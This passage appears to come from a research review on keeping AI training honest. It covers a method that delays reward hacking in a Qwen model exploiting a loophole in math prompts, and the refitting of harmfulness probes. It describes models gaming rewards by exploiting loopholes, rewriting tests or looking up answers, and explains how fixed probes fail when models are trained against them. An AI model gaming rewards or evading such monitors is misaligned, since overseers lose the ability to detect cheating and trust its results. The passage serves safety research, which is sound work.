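The test used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. With ordinary training, the model exploited the loophole almost all the time within about 50 steps. With $K = 1$, it hadn't reached that rate after 400 steps, and with $K = 5$ or $10$ it reached it at about step 200. The table gives the model's score on problems without the loophole.

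| Training | Highest score | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| $K = 1$ | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| $K = 5$ | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| $K = 10$ | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The restriction didn't prevent the model from learning the real task, and the highest scores were slightly better than with ordinary training. But the table stops after two passes, which is roughly 190 steps by the paper's batch settings. Deng and colleagues describe the runs with $K = 5$ and $10$ as free of hacking up to a point just after that. The method may delay reward hacking rather than prevent it.

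It's also unclear how much the clean directions contributed. The factors $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, so when $K$ is above 1, the method shrinks the gradient even within the trusted directions, and smaller updates could explain part of the delay. A comparison with randomly chosen directions would help separate the two effects, but the study doesn't include one.

The idea came from a difference in how the weights moved in a clean run and a run with reward hacking. In the clean run, the main direction of the weight changes at step 20 had a cosine of about 0.8 with the main direction at step 80. In the run with reward hacking, the cosine was roughly 0.2 lower. These are directions of change in the weights, not the representation of a concept. Unlike GRAFT, the method needs no monitor, but it gives developers no separate place where they could find cheating and delete it.

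### Letting the concept move

Developers who only need to detect a concept can let it move and refit the probe after each update. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their original direction during fine-tuning, which left them no closer to it than a random direction would be. Harmful and harmless answers still remained easy to tell apart.

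A fixed probe failed for a simpler reason. Its scores for harmful and harmless answers both fell until the average harmful answer was below the detection threshold, even though the two groups were still separate. Shire and Kim saw thresholds fail similarly after ordinary model updates, except that the scores shifted toward false alarms.

The 90-degree figure probably overstates how far concepts move in ordinary training. Here the model was trained against the probe, and each new probe gave it a new direction to be trained against. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions can also separate the same two groups, so a refitted probe can turn further than the concept does.

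Probes can be refitted without new labels. The harmfulness probes used the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers throughout. After each update, the researchers ran the current model on those answers to get new activations, then adjusted the probe. Labeling a new set of that size at each of the 50 training steps would have required 75,000 labels. Dingeto repaired old probes without using any labels.

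Old labels are enough for refitting a probe only while the labeled examples still represent the concept. Suppose an auditor has labeled transcripts in which a model cheats by rewriting tests, and the model later learns to cheat by looking up the answers. A probe refitted on the old transcripts may detect rewritten tests perfectly but miss the new method. The auditor would then need new examples, which are hard to find if the probe was the main way of noticing cheating.

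Labels do have one advantage over anchoring to an earlier checkpoint, since they come from outside the model. An anchor preserves whatever the checkpoint contained, including its mistakes. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) describes this problem in image classifiers. Some methods store maps of the pixels a classifier relied on and penalize later changes to those maps. If the classifier already recognized birds partly by the leaves behind them, the penalty preserves its reliance on the leaves. The paper's method instead directs the classifier toward features such as a curved beak, which separate models name and locate in each image.

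Refitting also assumes that the new direction plays the same role in the model as the old one. Fitting to labels only ensures that the probe separates the two labeled groups. Zhao and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions still represented those instructions as harmful. A refitted harmfulness probe would work well on such a model, even though the signal no longer led to refusal. An auditor who cares about the disposition has to check that the refitted direction still affects behavior, by adding it to the activations and by removing it. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, refusal directions recalculated during fine-tuning often failed that check.
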